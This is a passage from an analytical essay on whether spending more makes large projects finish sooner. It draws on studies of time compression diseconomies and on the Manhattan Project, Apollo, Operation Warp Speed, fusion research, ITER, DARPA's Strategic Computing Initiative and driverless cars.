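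The samples are small, and both Mansfield and Teece relied on managers' estimates of what a project would have cost at other durations. Estimates make it possible to compare the same project at two speeds, which records cannot do because each project was carried out at only one. But nobody can check the estimates. A manager who believes that haste is expensive will give figures that imply a trade-off, even if the project could have gone faster at no extra cost. Mansfield and colleagues also calculated how quickly the firms should have carried out their projects to maximize expected profit, assuming the managers' estimates were correct.

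### Oil and gas plants

In *Time compression (dis)economies*, Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018) found something very different in a much larger sample of 459 oil and gas investment projects around the world between 1997 and 2010. They estimated that about 88 percent of the projects had negative elasticities, meaning the firm could have finished sooner and also spent less. On average, finishing a month sooner would have cut a project's cost by $6.3 million. Only 12 percent showed the expected time compression diseconomies, where finishing sooner costs more.

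One possible reason is that delay also costs money, because a company pays for supervision, rented equipment and interest every month until a plant opens. Suppose a plant has a minimum schedule of 12 months, a lowest cost of $100 million and φ = 0.5 in Teece's formula, and each month on site adds $2 million of overhead.

| Duration (months) | Cost from Teece's formula ($ million) | Overhead ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
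|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 118 | 96 | 214 |
| 36 | 128 | 72 | 200 |
| 33 | 133 | 66 | 199 |
| 24 | 165 | 48 | 213 |
| 18 | 272 | 36 | 308 |

A firm that takes 48 months could save $15 million by finishing 15 months sooner, but a firm that takes 24 months would have to pay an extra $95 million to finish six months sooner. Scherer had similarly written in 1966 that organizational factors might well make costs rise again for very slow projects. If most of the oil and gas projects took longer than their cheapest duration, they would have negative elasticities, even though speeding them up enough would still be very expensive.

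So both sets of results may be right. The managers were probably describing projects already running efficiently, while many of the oil and gas projects weren't. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida say that time compression diseconomies are less common than other researchers had assumed, but that their results don't rule them out. We also can't use the average saving of $6.3 million a month to predict what would happen if a company tried to finish a project two years sooner.

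### Are well-run projects simply fast and cheap?

Another possibility is that the same problems make a project both slow and expensive. If a contractor finds contaminated soil, the plant will open later and cost more. Hurrying the contractor wouldn't remove the contamination, but comparing the plant with one built on clean ground would make it look as if finishing sooner saves money.

Good management could make a project both fast and cheap, as Gaffney and colleagues warned about software teams. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida found that firms used time more efficiently if they were larger, had more experienced managers or invested more in research and development. Projects also did better in richer and more politically stable countries, but a firm can't change those conditions by speeding up its own project.

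Teece found that larger firms had higher elasticities, which can be reconciled with the results for firm size if larger firms waste less time to begin with. A firm with no slack left has to pay for any further speed, while a poorly run firm can first remove the causes of its delays.

Simply comparing short and long projects can give a misleading picture of what it costs to finish sooner. *IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment* (Lichtenberg, 1988) used a US Defense Department database of thousands of projects that defense contractors had carried out since the late 1970s. In basic research, projects that lasted 1 percent longer used 1.27 percent more labor. Harder questions take longer and need more people, and the database doesn't record how hard each question was, so this result doesn't mean that a contractor could save labor by setting an earlier deadline. Unmeasured difficulty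 is probably less of a problem for Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, because the size of an oil plant is easier to measure than the difficulty of a research question, but size alone doesn't account for contaminated soil or a weak contractor.

Some observed data also link speed to worse results. *The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) found that fertility clinics in the United Kingdom that accumulated experience faster had lower success rates, and that the effect was worse at clinics that mainly treated complex cases. This is also a correlation, and fast-growing clinics may differ in other ways that affect their results. But it suggests that a team learns less from its practice when it packs that practice into less time. The entry on time compression diseconomies in the *Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management* similarly emphasizes that resources take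 time to accumulate and that a firm can absorb them only so quickly.

Teams need to learn less when they build a familiar kind of plant than when they develop a new technology, so I expect the oil and gas results to apply best to repeated construction and the managers' estimates to be a better guide to new products. Even for construction, the results give little support to spending more to save time. If 88 percent of the projects could have finished sooner for less money, most had delays that their firms could have reduced without a larger budget. This also complicates the study of crash programs, because a government that sets one up usually changes managers and priorities as well as the budget, and some of the time saved may come from the new managers and priorities.

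## Why did the Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed finish quickly?

A crash program is a project given very large resources so that it will finish years earlier than it otherwise would. The best-known examples are the Manhattan Project and Apollo. A more recent one is Operation Warp Speed, the US program for COVID-19 vaccines.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Operation Warp Speed |
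|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1942 | May 1961 | May 2020 |
| First success | July 1945 | July 1969 | December 2020 |
| Duration | 3.5 years | 8.2 years | 7 months |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $25.8 billion | about $18 billion |
| Peak share of US GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| Peak workforce | 125,000 | about 433,000, for all of NASA | no comparable count |

In all three projects, the government paid for a lot of work before anyone knew whether it would be needed. It is hard to say how much time this saved, because each project also started with advantages that hadn't come from spending.

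### The Manhattan Project

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Other physicists followed this up quickly (Gosling, 2010, *The Manhattan Project*), and by March 1940 they had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235, an isotope that makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. But a bomb needs a chain reaction with fast neutrons, and nobody had enough enriched uranium to find out whether that was possible.

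Martin and Halina say in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the hard scientific work was over before the project started. This is fair for basic nuclear theory, but it understates the risk that the project would fail. When President Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942, nobody had produced a nuclear chain reaction or enough plutonium to weigh.

Physicists had a short list of ways to get material for a bomb. They could separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium with magnets, by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers, or by heating a liquid uranium compound, or they could make plutonium in a reactor. The project eventually built full-size plants for all four methods, three at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, estimates that the two sites took about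 80 percent of the money. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took only 4 percent.

To save time, engineers started building these plants before they had solved the technical problems. Some of the first magnets at Oak Ridge short-circuited in 1943 and had to go back to the manufacturer. Work on the gas plant began before anyone had a satisfactory barrier, and in early 1944 the project switched to a different type and had to re-equip the factory that made the barriers. At Hanford, the first large reactor lost power within hours of starting up in September 1944, because one of its waste products absorbed neutrons. DuPont, which built the reactor, had added about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, and filling them solved the problem.

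Hanford was also a gamble on the design of the bomb. Los Alamos planned to detonate plutonium with a gun that fired one piece into another. In 1944, tests of the first reactor-made plutonium showed that some of its atoms split spontaneously so often that the bomb would blow itself apart before the pieces came together. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, gave up on the plutonium gun in July. In August he reorganized the laboratory around implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. A small group had been studying implosion since 1943, and the laboratory tested the first implosion bomb eleven months after the reorganization. If implosion had failed, the $390 million plant at Hanford would have been making plutonium that nobody could use.

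The Manhattan Project's haste was expensive. Stine's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) reports that the project was originally estimated to cost $148 million for 1942 to 1944 and had cost $2.2 billion by 1946. By December 1942, Roosevelt's adviser Vannevar Bush was guessing $400 million, and according to Wellerstein the true cost was about five times that. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the cost at $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945.

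Sources disagree about when Manhattan Project spending peaked. Stine gives 1946, but Brookings gives 1944, and a graph of the project's own records in Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* shows monthly spending and staff both peaking around 1944. Stine's percentages also fit 1944 better. She puts the peak at 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), which implies that federal spending was about 40 percent of GDP. That was roughly true in 1944, but the share had fallen to about 25 percent by 1946. In 1944, 0.4 percent of GDP was about $0.9 billion, so nearly half of the wartime cost fell in that year.

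The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at about 125,000 in June 1944. Turnover was so high that probably half a million people worked on the project at some point during the war.

### How many years did the money save?

The Manhattan Project tested a plutonium bomb on July 16, 1945, and the US dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima three weeks later, on August 6. Either route alone would have produced a bomb by that August, so in hindsight pursuing both saved almost no time. But nobody could have known in 1942 which route to drop, and having two protected the project if one failed. The three ways of enriching uranium, by contrast, turned out to depend on one another. In 1945 the heating plant enriched the uranium slightly, the gas plant enriched it further, and the magnets completed the enrichment.

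To estimate how much time the whole program saved, we need to know how long a bomb would have taken with ordinary funding. Germany's effort doesn't show this, because its officials never funded a full program. In 1942 they expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war. Gosling thinks Germany was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. Britain did important early theoretical work but couldn't spare the resources for a full program while fighting for survival, so it sent its scientists to work on the American one.

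The postwar bomb programs are a more useful comparison. The Soviet Union began a crash program after Hiroshima and tested a bomb in August 1949, four years later. In January 1947 Britain decided to build a bomb, and it tested one in October 1952, five years and nine months later. Both countries knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Soviet spies had also obtained the American plutonium design, and some of the British scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

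At the British pace, a project that started in January 1942 would have tested its first bomb in October 1947, a little over two years later than the Americans did. The time saved was probably greater, because a slow American project would have had to discover for itself what the British already knew. But postwar Britain was much poorer than the United States, so an American project on a modest budget might have gone faster than the British one. Levin and Maas's loose figure of more than a decade would put the time saved above six years. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of two to seven years, and some of that comes from the decision to start during the war. In peacetime, the government might not have paid for the plants at all.

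### Apollo

When President Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing in May 1961, the United States had sent one astronaut into space, for 15 minutes. But NASA, the US space agency, had already started work that Apollo would use. According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, NASA had considered plans for a crewed landing as early as 1959 and pursued concept studies in 1960, so it could answer quickly when Kennedy asked what was possible. Its engineers were also developing the Saturn I rocket, which first flew in October 1961, and the large engine that later powered the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket. Counting from Kennedy's speech therefore makes Apollo look a year or two faster than it was.

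Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* reconstructs the program's spending from NASA's budget documents. Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so fiscal 1969 ended three weeks before the first Moon landing.

| Fiscal year | Apollo spending ($ billion) | Of which new facilities ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1961 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 1962 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 1963 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| 1964 | 3.17 | 0.64 |
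| 1965 | 3.20 | 0.22 |
| 1966 | 3.33 | 0.03 |
| 1967 | 3.38 | 0.04 |
| 1968 | 3.01 | 0.02 |
| 1969 | 2.45 | 0 |

NASA had committed almost 95 percent of the money for facilities by June 1965, four years before the first Moon landing. That kept launch pads and test stands from delaying the rockets. Total spending peaked in 1967 in the dollars of the time. Adjusted for inflation, it peaked in 1966, according to The Planetary Society.

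Stine puts Apollo's peak spending at 0.4 percent of GDP, while Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get?* uses 0.8 percent. The figures differ because Stine counts only Apollo, at $3.0 billion in fiscal 1966, and Epoch AI counts everything NASA did. The *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* lists $5.25 billion in budget authority for NASA in 1965, a little over 0.7 percent of GDP, and NASA's cash spending a year later was nearly 0.8 percent. Stine relied on an older NASA table that Dreier found to be full of errors, but Dreier's own figure for 1966 also comes to about 0.4 percent. The lower figure is a better measure of the cost of the Moon landing because the higher one includes satellites and planetary probes.

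The workforce grew about as fast as the budget. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* lists 36,500 contractor employees in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965, an increase of about 60 percent a year. That is twice the rate that Vyssotsky, the Bell Laboratories engineer whom Brooks cited, thought a large project could sustain. NASA grew this quickly by hiring companies that already had experienced teams. American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* describes how Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built one stage of the Saturn V, and says the rocket's main contractors had more than 250 subcontractors. NASA's total workforce, including industry and universities, peaked at 433,000, according to Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*. By 1969 it had fallen by 190,000.

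NASA saved time at little cost by choosing lunar-orbit rendezvous in July 1962, after more than a year of argument. In this plan, a small lander leaves the main spacecraft in orbit around the Moon and later returns to it, so a single Saturn V could launch the whole mission. Landing the entire spacecraft would have required a much larger rocket, and assembling it in Earth orbit would have taken two Saturn V launches per mission. Unlike the Manhattan Project, NASA compared its options on paper and built only one. But the plan depended on bringing two spacecraft together in orbit, which nobody had yet done, and on a completely new vehicle, the lunar module. The module ran late and still wasn't ready for a crew in December 1968, so NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon without one.

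The other decision was to fly the complete Saturn V from its first launch, which is known as all-up testing. Engineers had planned to fly the first stage with dummy upper stages and then add the working stages one at a time, but in 1963 George Mueller, who ran NASA's crewed programs, told them to fly all the working stages together. Each test this removed would have used up a rocket and probably taken several months. The first flight, Apollo 4, went well on November 9, 1967. On the second, two engines shut down early and another failed to restart. NASA still put astronauts on the third, and the sixth Saturn V carried the first crew to land on the Moon.

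The worst consequence of the hurry may have been the fire of January 27, 1967, which killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee in their spacecraft during a launch rehearsal. The cabin was full of pure oxygen and flammable material, and the crew couldn't open the hatch quickly. Investigators also found poor design and workmanship. It is hard to know how many of these faults a slower program would have caught. The first crewed flight was 20 months late, but the landing probably slipped by much less, because the Saturn V and the lunar module weren't ready to fly in early 1967 either.

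Apollo kept close to its budget. NASA first estimated about $20 billion through the end of the decade, and by Dreier's count it had spent $21.8 billion by June 1969. NASA's administrator, James Webb, had tried to protect the program by asking for more than he expected to get. At one point in 1963, he projected more than $35 billion for NASA through 1970.

Artemis, NASA's current program to return to the Moon, is the closest slower counterpart to Apollo. In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, Dreier (2026) puts Apollo's cost up to its first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars and projects roughly $105 billion for Artemis, counted from 2017. By March 2026, Artemis had already taken longer than Apollo without landing anyone, even though its engineers could build on what Apollo had learned. This is some evidence that Apollo's larger budget made it several years faster.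 But Artemis also had less political urgency, stricter safety standards and, at first, no target date for a landing, so the budget can't explain the whole difference.

### Operation Warp Speed

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. Within days, the US National Institutes of Health and the company Moderna had designed a vaccine, and the first volunteer received it on March 16. The government announced Operation Warp Speed two months later. In December, the Food and Drug Administration authorized a vaccine from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech, and Moderna's a week later. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for the mumps vaccine in the 1960s.

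Researchers had done much of the difficult work before the pandemic. They had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003, and by 2017 they knew how to hold the spike protein on the virus's surface in the shape the immune system needs to recognize. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown in 2005 how to alter messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries the instructions for making a protein, so that it causes less inflammation. No mRNA vaccine had reached the market, but companies could already design one from a virus's genome alone.

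Warp Speed's budget rose from about $10 billion to about $18 billion. It backed six vaccines, two based on mRNA, two that used a harmless virus as a carrier and two made from purified protein. The FDA eventually authorized four of them. All six targeted the spike protein, so they would probably have failed together if that had been the wrong target.

Normally a company waits until a vaccine looks likely to succeed before it pays for large-scale production. Warp Speed paid for factories and doses while the trials were still running, so doses were ready when the vaccines were authorized, although authorization itself didn't come any sooner. By the end of January 2021, companies had released about 64 million doses, well short of the program's goal of 300 million. A company that had waited for authorization before starting production would have had almost none by then.

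Federal money had less effect on the date of the first authorization. Pfizer paid for its own trials, though the government had agreed to buy 100 million doses if the vaccine succeeded, and it finished a week before Moderna, whose development the government funded. Pfizer could afford the risk, but Moderna had never sold a product and probably couldn't have started a 30,000-person trial so soon on its own. Britain and China also approved their own vaccines at the end of December, which suggests that much of the speed came from causes that all the developers shared.

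Faster regulation was one reason Operation Warp Speed finished quickly. The FDA let companies combine stages of testing that they would normally run in sequence, and it took three weeks to authorize Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use. Full approval came eight months later. The FDA also wanted companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose, a wait that more money couldn't shorten.

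High infection rates also shortened the vaccine trials, because researchers can report results once enough volunteers have caught the disease. Suppose a company needs 150 cases and gives 15,000 volunteers a placebo. If 0.5 percent of them fall ill each month, close to the rate in Moderna's trial, that group produces 75 cases a month and the trial takes two months. At 0.1 percent a month, the trial would take ten months, or need five times as many volunteers to finish in two. When infections fell in Britain in the summer of 2020, Oxford University's researchers relied partly on volunteers in Brazil and South Africa.

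Emergency authorization saved perhaps eight months, and the high infection rate may have saved about as much. Warp Speed's money mainly shortened the wait between authorization and mass vaccination and helped smaller companies keep up with Pfizer.

The program also wasted some money. Workers at a factory in Baltimore contaminated as many as 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. The government had committed up to about $3 billion to the two vaccines that the FDA never authorized, though other countries widely used one of them, AstraZeneca's.

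### What the three shared

All three projects had a goal that was easy to check. Martin and Halina point out that everyone on the Manhattan Project knew after the first test that they had succeeded, and a Moon landing or a successful vaccine trial is nearly as clear. Researchers could already list most of what each project had to build, and the government could call on large industries that knew how to build similar things. Money paid for overlapping work and, for the bomb and the vaccines, for several approaches at once. Operation Warp Speed also relied on decades of earlier mRNA research, which no budget could have produced within 2020.

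Their sponsors also tolerated waste. Stine writes that congressional leaders gave the War Department essentially a "blank check" for the bomb in February 1944. With an ordinary budget, a project that cost five times its estimate might well have lost its funding before it finished.

All three projects succeeded, so we can't tell which of their shared features mattered. A failed crash program might have had the same ones. The problem is worse because people tend to cite famous successes. Wellerstein notes that someone calls for a new Manhattan Project almost every week, while few people ask for another War on Cancer, even though that program made real progress. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that Apollo is a better model for an AGI program, but Apollo is also a famous success. Levin and Maas think a sprint toward AGI is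 worth taking seriously even if nine out of ten attempts turn out to be premature. If that happened, later writers would probably use the remaining attempt as their example.

Stine's comparison also includes a program people rarely cite as a model, the US government's expanded energy research after the 1973 oil crisis. Between 1975 and 1980 the government spent an average of $7 billion a year on it in 2008 dollars, as much as Apollo's average and more than the Manhattan Project's. Stine reports that people have generally viewed the results as less successful. She points out that the program had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and that its technologies had to sell in a market, whereas the government was the only customer for the bomb and the Moon landing.

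## Why did fusion power, Strategic Computing and driverless cars take longer than planned?

The US government spent more on fusion power and other technologies after the 1973 oil crisis. Its planners hoped to have a demonstration fusion power plant running in the 1990s, but no country has built one yet.

The US government never provided most of the money that the plan for fusion power required. But governments and companies spent heavily on the ITER fusion reactor, the Strategic Computing Initiative and driverless cars, and all three still ran years late.

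### The 1976 fusion plan

A fusion reactor releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen. The fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and would destroy any solid container. The leading design, the tokamak, uses magnets to hold the plasma inside a doughnut-shaped chamber.

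In its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) compared five programs for building a demonstration fusion reactor, each with a different level of spending. ERDA warned that the program with the lowest spending might never lead to a practical system. For each of the other four, it estimated when the reactor could be built and how much the program would cost.

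| Program | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 onward ($ billion, 1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately expanding | 2005 | 16.2 |
| Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| Accelerated | 1993 | 14.8 |
| Maximum effective effort | 1990 | 20.1 |

The accelerated program was the cheapest because a slower one would have needed staff and laboratories for more years. Finishing three years earlier, in 1990, would have cost 36 percent more. The planners therefore expected the same pattern as in the oil and gas example, where speeding up a slow project saves money until the schedule gets tight.

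The planners treated the aggressive program, with a reactor in 1998, as their reference case. The next table compares that program and the moderately expanding one with the budgets the government actually provided. Those budgets come from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*, converted to 1978 dollars using the price index in that document.

| Fiscal year | Plan for 2005 ($ million) | Plan for 1998 ($ million) | Actual budget ($ million) |
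|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 332 |
| 1982 | 403 | 755 | 328 |
| 1986 | 506 | 794 | 229 |
| 1990 | 613 | 746 | 173 |
| 1995 | 600 | 1,041 | 166 |
| 1998 | 683 | 654 | 105 |

From 1978 to 1984, the fusion program received almost 90 percent of the funding that the 2005 plan required. After that, its budget fell nearly every year, although every version of the plan required it to grow. By 1998 the government had spent about $4.6 billion in 1978 dollars, 30 percent of the reference plan's cost.

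A 1980 law set 2000 as the target for demonstrating fusion power (Rowberg, 2000, *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*). *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* calls this a "$20 billion, 20 year" effort. But the energy crisis passed, and the US Department of Energy (1985) cited changed energy and economic circumstances as a reason to revise its priorities. The administration then asked for much less money. Congress never openly gave up the goal, but in several years it provided less than the administration requested. The 1996 budget was about a third smaller than the one before. By then the official target had moved to a demonstration plant in 2025 and commercial power in about 2040, according to AIP's *Department of Energy FY94 Budget* (1993).

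### Would full funding have produced a reactor by 1998?

Nobody tried the 1976 fusion plan, as people who blame underfunding point out, but its planners knew that problems other than money could also delay them. Electrons in a typical experiment of the time were between a tenth and a fifth as hot as a reactor needed. The beams that heated the plasma delivered about 0.3 megawatts, and a reactor might need 100. Theory also predicted that the way plasma loses energy would change significantly just above the temperatures that experiments had reached.

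The planners allowed for this uncertainty in their dates. On the reference plan's budget, the reactor might move up to 1995 if results were good or slip to 2005 if they were disappointing. If results were poor, they planned to reassess the program in 1982 and gave no date for the reactor. Ten years later the choice of design was still open. ERAB (1986), a board that advised the Department of Energy, warned that focusing too early on the conventional tokamak could delay an attractive commercial reactor if a different design turned out to be better.

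The United States also did only about a third of the world's fusion research in 1976, by ERDA's estimate. Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union had their own programs, and none of them built a demonstration reactor either. I think full funding would probably have given the United States its large experiments many years sooner. A power plant opening in 1998 is much less likely, judging partly by what happened when governments did pay for a very large tokamak.

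### ITER

ITER is an experimental tokamak in southern France. The European Union, the United States, China, Russia, Japan, India and South Korea are building it. They want it to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, though it won't generate electricity.

ITER's members founded the organization in 2006 and expected the first plasma in 2016. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the cost estimate had risen to around €15 billion by 2010, and that the first plasma then slipped to 2019, 2020 and 2025. In 2024 the organization replaced its schedule again and added about €5 billion to the cost. The total cost is uncertain because members contribute most of the parts instead of paying cash. ITER (2024) compares the two latest schedules.

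| Milestone | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Deuterium–tritium fusion | 2035 | 2039 |

The first row makes the latest delay look worse than it is. Under the 2016 schedule, ITER would have run a brief test at 100,000 amperes in 2025, followed by years of further assembly. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* explains that research will now start at 15 million amperes with a more complete machine. Deuterium–tritium fusion, the project's main purpose, is four years behind the 2016 schedule, but first plasma is 18 years behind the 2006 schedule.

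Alain Becoulet of the ITER Organization blames the fusion project's delays on late deliveries, poor quality in some parts, problems with the regulator, the COVID-19 pandemic and unrealistic plans. He doesn't list a shortage of money. In 2014 an independent review described the project as being in "a malaise" and recommended overhauling its management.

The members divided the manufacturing among themselves so that each would gain industrial experience. For example, Korea made four of the nine sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the plasma, and Europe made five. The last of the nine arrived on October 2, 2026. According to OKDIARIO's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026), the European sections took 16 years and more than 2 million hours of work. That is an average of about 80 full-time workers, each working 1,600 hours a year. Companies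 probably spent much of the 16 years settling the design, passing inspections and correcting faults, which extra welders wouldn't have sped up much.

Some of the faults were discovered only after assembly had begun. In late 2021, tests found leaks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the magnets. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026) describes cracks up to 2.2 millimeters deep, which formed because chlorine left over from silver plating corroded metal already stressed by bending and welding. The organization decided to replace about 23 kilometers of pipe, and workers had to lift a finished section back out of the reactor pit. A company that had built ten such machines would have known about the problem. By October 2026 workers had installed six of the nine sections, and they expect to install the last by mid-2027.

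### Private fusion companies

Private investors are now paying for many other attempts. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* (2026) counts 66 private fusion projects and 116 public ones in an International Atomic Energy Agency database. In February 2026 the US company Helion became the first private developer to demonstrate measurable deuterium–tritium fusion, at a plasma temperature of 150 million degrees. According to POWER's *Research Brings Results in Search for ‘Holy Grail’ of Clean Energy*, another US company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, is building a tokamak called SPARC that it expects to produce net energy, and then plans to build a power plant in Virginia.

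If one of these companies opens a power plant before ITER burns its first tritium in 2039, that would not prove that ITER's management was the whole problem. Commonwealth relies on magnets made from high-temperature superconductors, which allow a much smaller tokamak. Physicists discovered those materials in 1986, ten years after ERDA wrote its plan, so no fusion budget of the 1970s could have paid for the same machine.

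### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which Levin and Maas cite as an attempt to engineer AI too early, cost about $1 billion over ten years. According to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology, the money went to computer architectures, faster chips and three military applications. The Army would get robotic vehicles, the Air Force an automated assistant for pilots, and the Navy software to help manage a battle.

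The encyclopedia article *Strategic Computing Initiative* quotes the program's historians, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, as saying that the program aimed to build a machine that would run ten billion instructions per second and "see, hear, speak, and think like a human". Companies and universities would build the parts separately, and DARPA would eventually combine them into one system.

When Edison tested many filament materials at once, he needed only one to work, but DARPA's plan needed every part to work, so an excellent chip could not make up for poor vision software. If a system depends on four separate advances and each has a 70 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all four do is only 24 percent. Spending enough to raise each chance to 80 percent raises the combined chance to 41 percent.

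DARPA's managers disagreed about whether to promise applications. Robert Kahn, who led its computing research, thought technology developed too unpredictably to promise them. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, was more willing to name specific applications. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* says this helped him sell the program in Washington. A target chosen partly to win a budget is a poor estimate of how long the work should take, so missing it is only weak evidence that the engineers were slow.

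By the late 1980s, Strategic Computing was clearly not going to achieve machine intelligence. DARPA had cut its AI spending in 1987, when Jack Schwartz took over its computing office, so underfunding was partly to blame in the later years. I doubt steady funding would have changed the outcome much. Gwern suggests in *ARPA and SCI* that many of the goals were premature, perhaps because of bottlenecks the program couldn't overcome.

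A lack of computing power was probably one reason Strategic Computing took longer than planned. Its target of ten billion instructions per second was very ambitious in 1983, but each chip in the earlier training example sustains 400 trillion operations per second, which is about 40,000 times as fast. Laboratories now use thousands of such chips to train one model. The planners badly underestimated how much computing they would need, and no amount of money could have bought enough in the 1980s.

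DARPA returned to driverless vehicles in 2004 with the Grand Challenges, a series of prize races. If computers double in power every two years, they become about a thousand times as powerful in 20 years, so the new teams started with computing power that the old program could not have bought. No vehicle finished the first race, but five finished the second, in 2005. Several of the competing engineers later helped start the driverless car industry.

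### Driverless cars

Google began developing a driverless car in 2009. Over the next decade, several companies said that the public would soon be riding in one.

| Company | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google | In 2012, available to ordinary people within five years | Its successor, Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020 |
| Ford | In 2016, a driverless ride service in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint developer, Argo AI, in 2022 |
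| General Motors | In 2017, robotaxis in large cities in 2019 | It stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024, after spending more than $10 billion |
| Tesla | In 2019, a million robotaxis in 2020 | It began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

Uber sold its driverless car unit in 2020, and Apple canceled its car in 2024. The consulting firm McKinsey's rough estimate is that the industry had spent about $100 billion by 2022. That is more than a third of what Apollo cost up to the first Moon landing, after adjusting for inflation. But dozens of companies spent that money, often working separately on the same problems.

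Driverless taxis now operate on a large scale, but most of the companies that promised them were wrong about the date by years. In September 2026 Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, or about 51,000 a day. Nearly half of the miles its cars drive there are without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

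Driverless cars could handle ordinary traffic more easily than rare events. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, but Cruise's engineers hadn't prepared the software for a person trapped underneath. California suspended the company's permits three weeks later.

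Serious mistakes by driverless cars become harder to study as the cars improve. Suppose a company's fleet drives a million miles a month. If the software makes a serious mistake every 10,000 miles, the engineers get 100 examples a month to learn from. If it makes one every million miles, they get one example a month, and the company would need a fleet a hundred times as large to keep learning at the same speed. Engineers can also test software in a simulator, but that works best for situations someone has already thought of or recorded.

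Proving that the cars are safe takes even more driving. In the US, about one person dies in a road crash for every 80 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a company needs about three times that distance, or 240 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need 48 years to cover it. Five thousand cars could do it in less than a year, so in principle money can solve this problem. But a company can't responsibly put 5,000 unproven cars on the road, and after a major change to the software, the earlier miles are weaker evidence of safety.

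Extra spending also shortens only part of each round of improvement. Suppose a company needs 20 rounds, each with two months of driving to find mistakes and two months to correct and retest the software. That takes 80 months. With twice as many cars, the driving takes one month per round and the program takes 60 months. Even with unlimited cars, it takes 40 months. The engineers also can't know at the start whether they will need 20 rounds or 50.

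Driverless cars are therefore the clearest case here of companies spending heavily and still missing their dates. The spending may nevertheless have saved time. Waymo survived partly because Alphabet, Google's parent company, could pay for many years of losses, and a poorer company might have taken longer or given up.

### How often do large projects finish on time?

These cases are famous partly because they were late, so they can't show how common delay is. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford University, has collected a much broader sample. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, his database contains more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields and 136 countries, going back to 1910. They include Olympic Games, nuclear plants and space telescopes. Of these projects, 91.5 percent exceeded their budget, their schedule or both.

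Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) reports newer, more detailed results from Flyvbjerg's colleague Alexander Budzier, who has data on more than 22,000 projects.

| Result | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| On budget or better | 50% |
| On budget and on time | 8% |
| On budget, on time and with the promised benefits | 0.5% |

Half of the projects kept to their budgets, but only about one in six of those also finished on time. Deadlines seem harder to keep than budgets, perhaps because managers can limit spending by cutting features or refusing requests but can't make a late supplier deliver.

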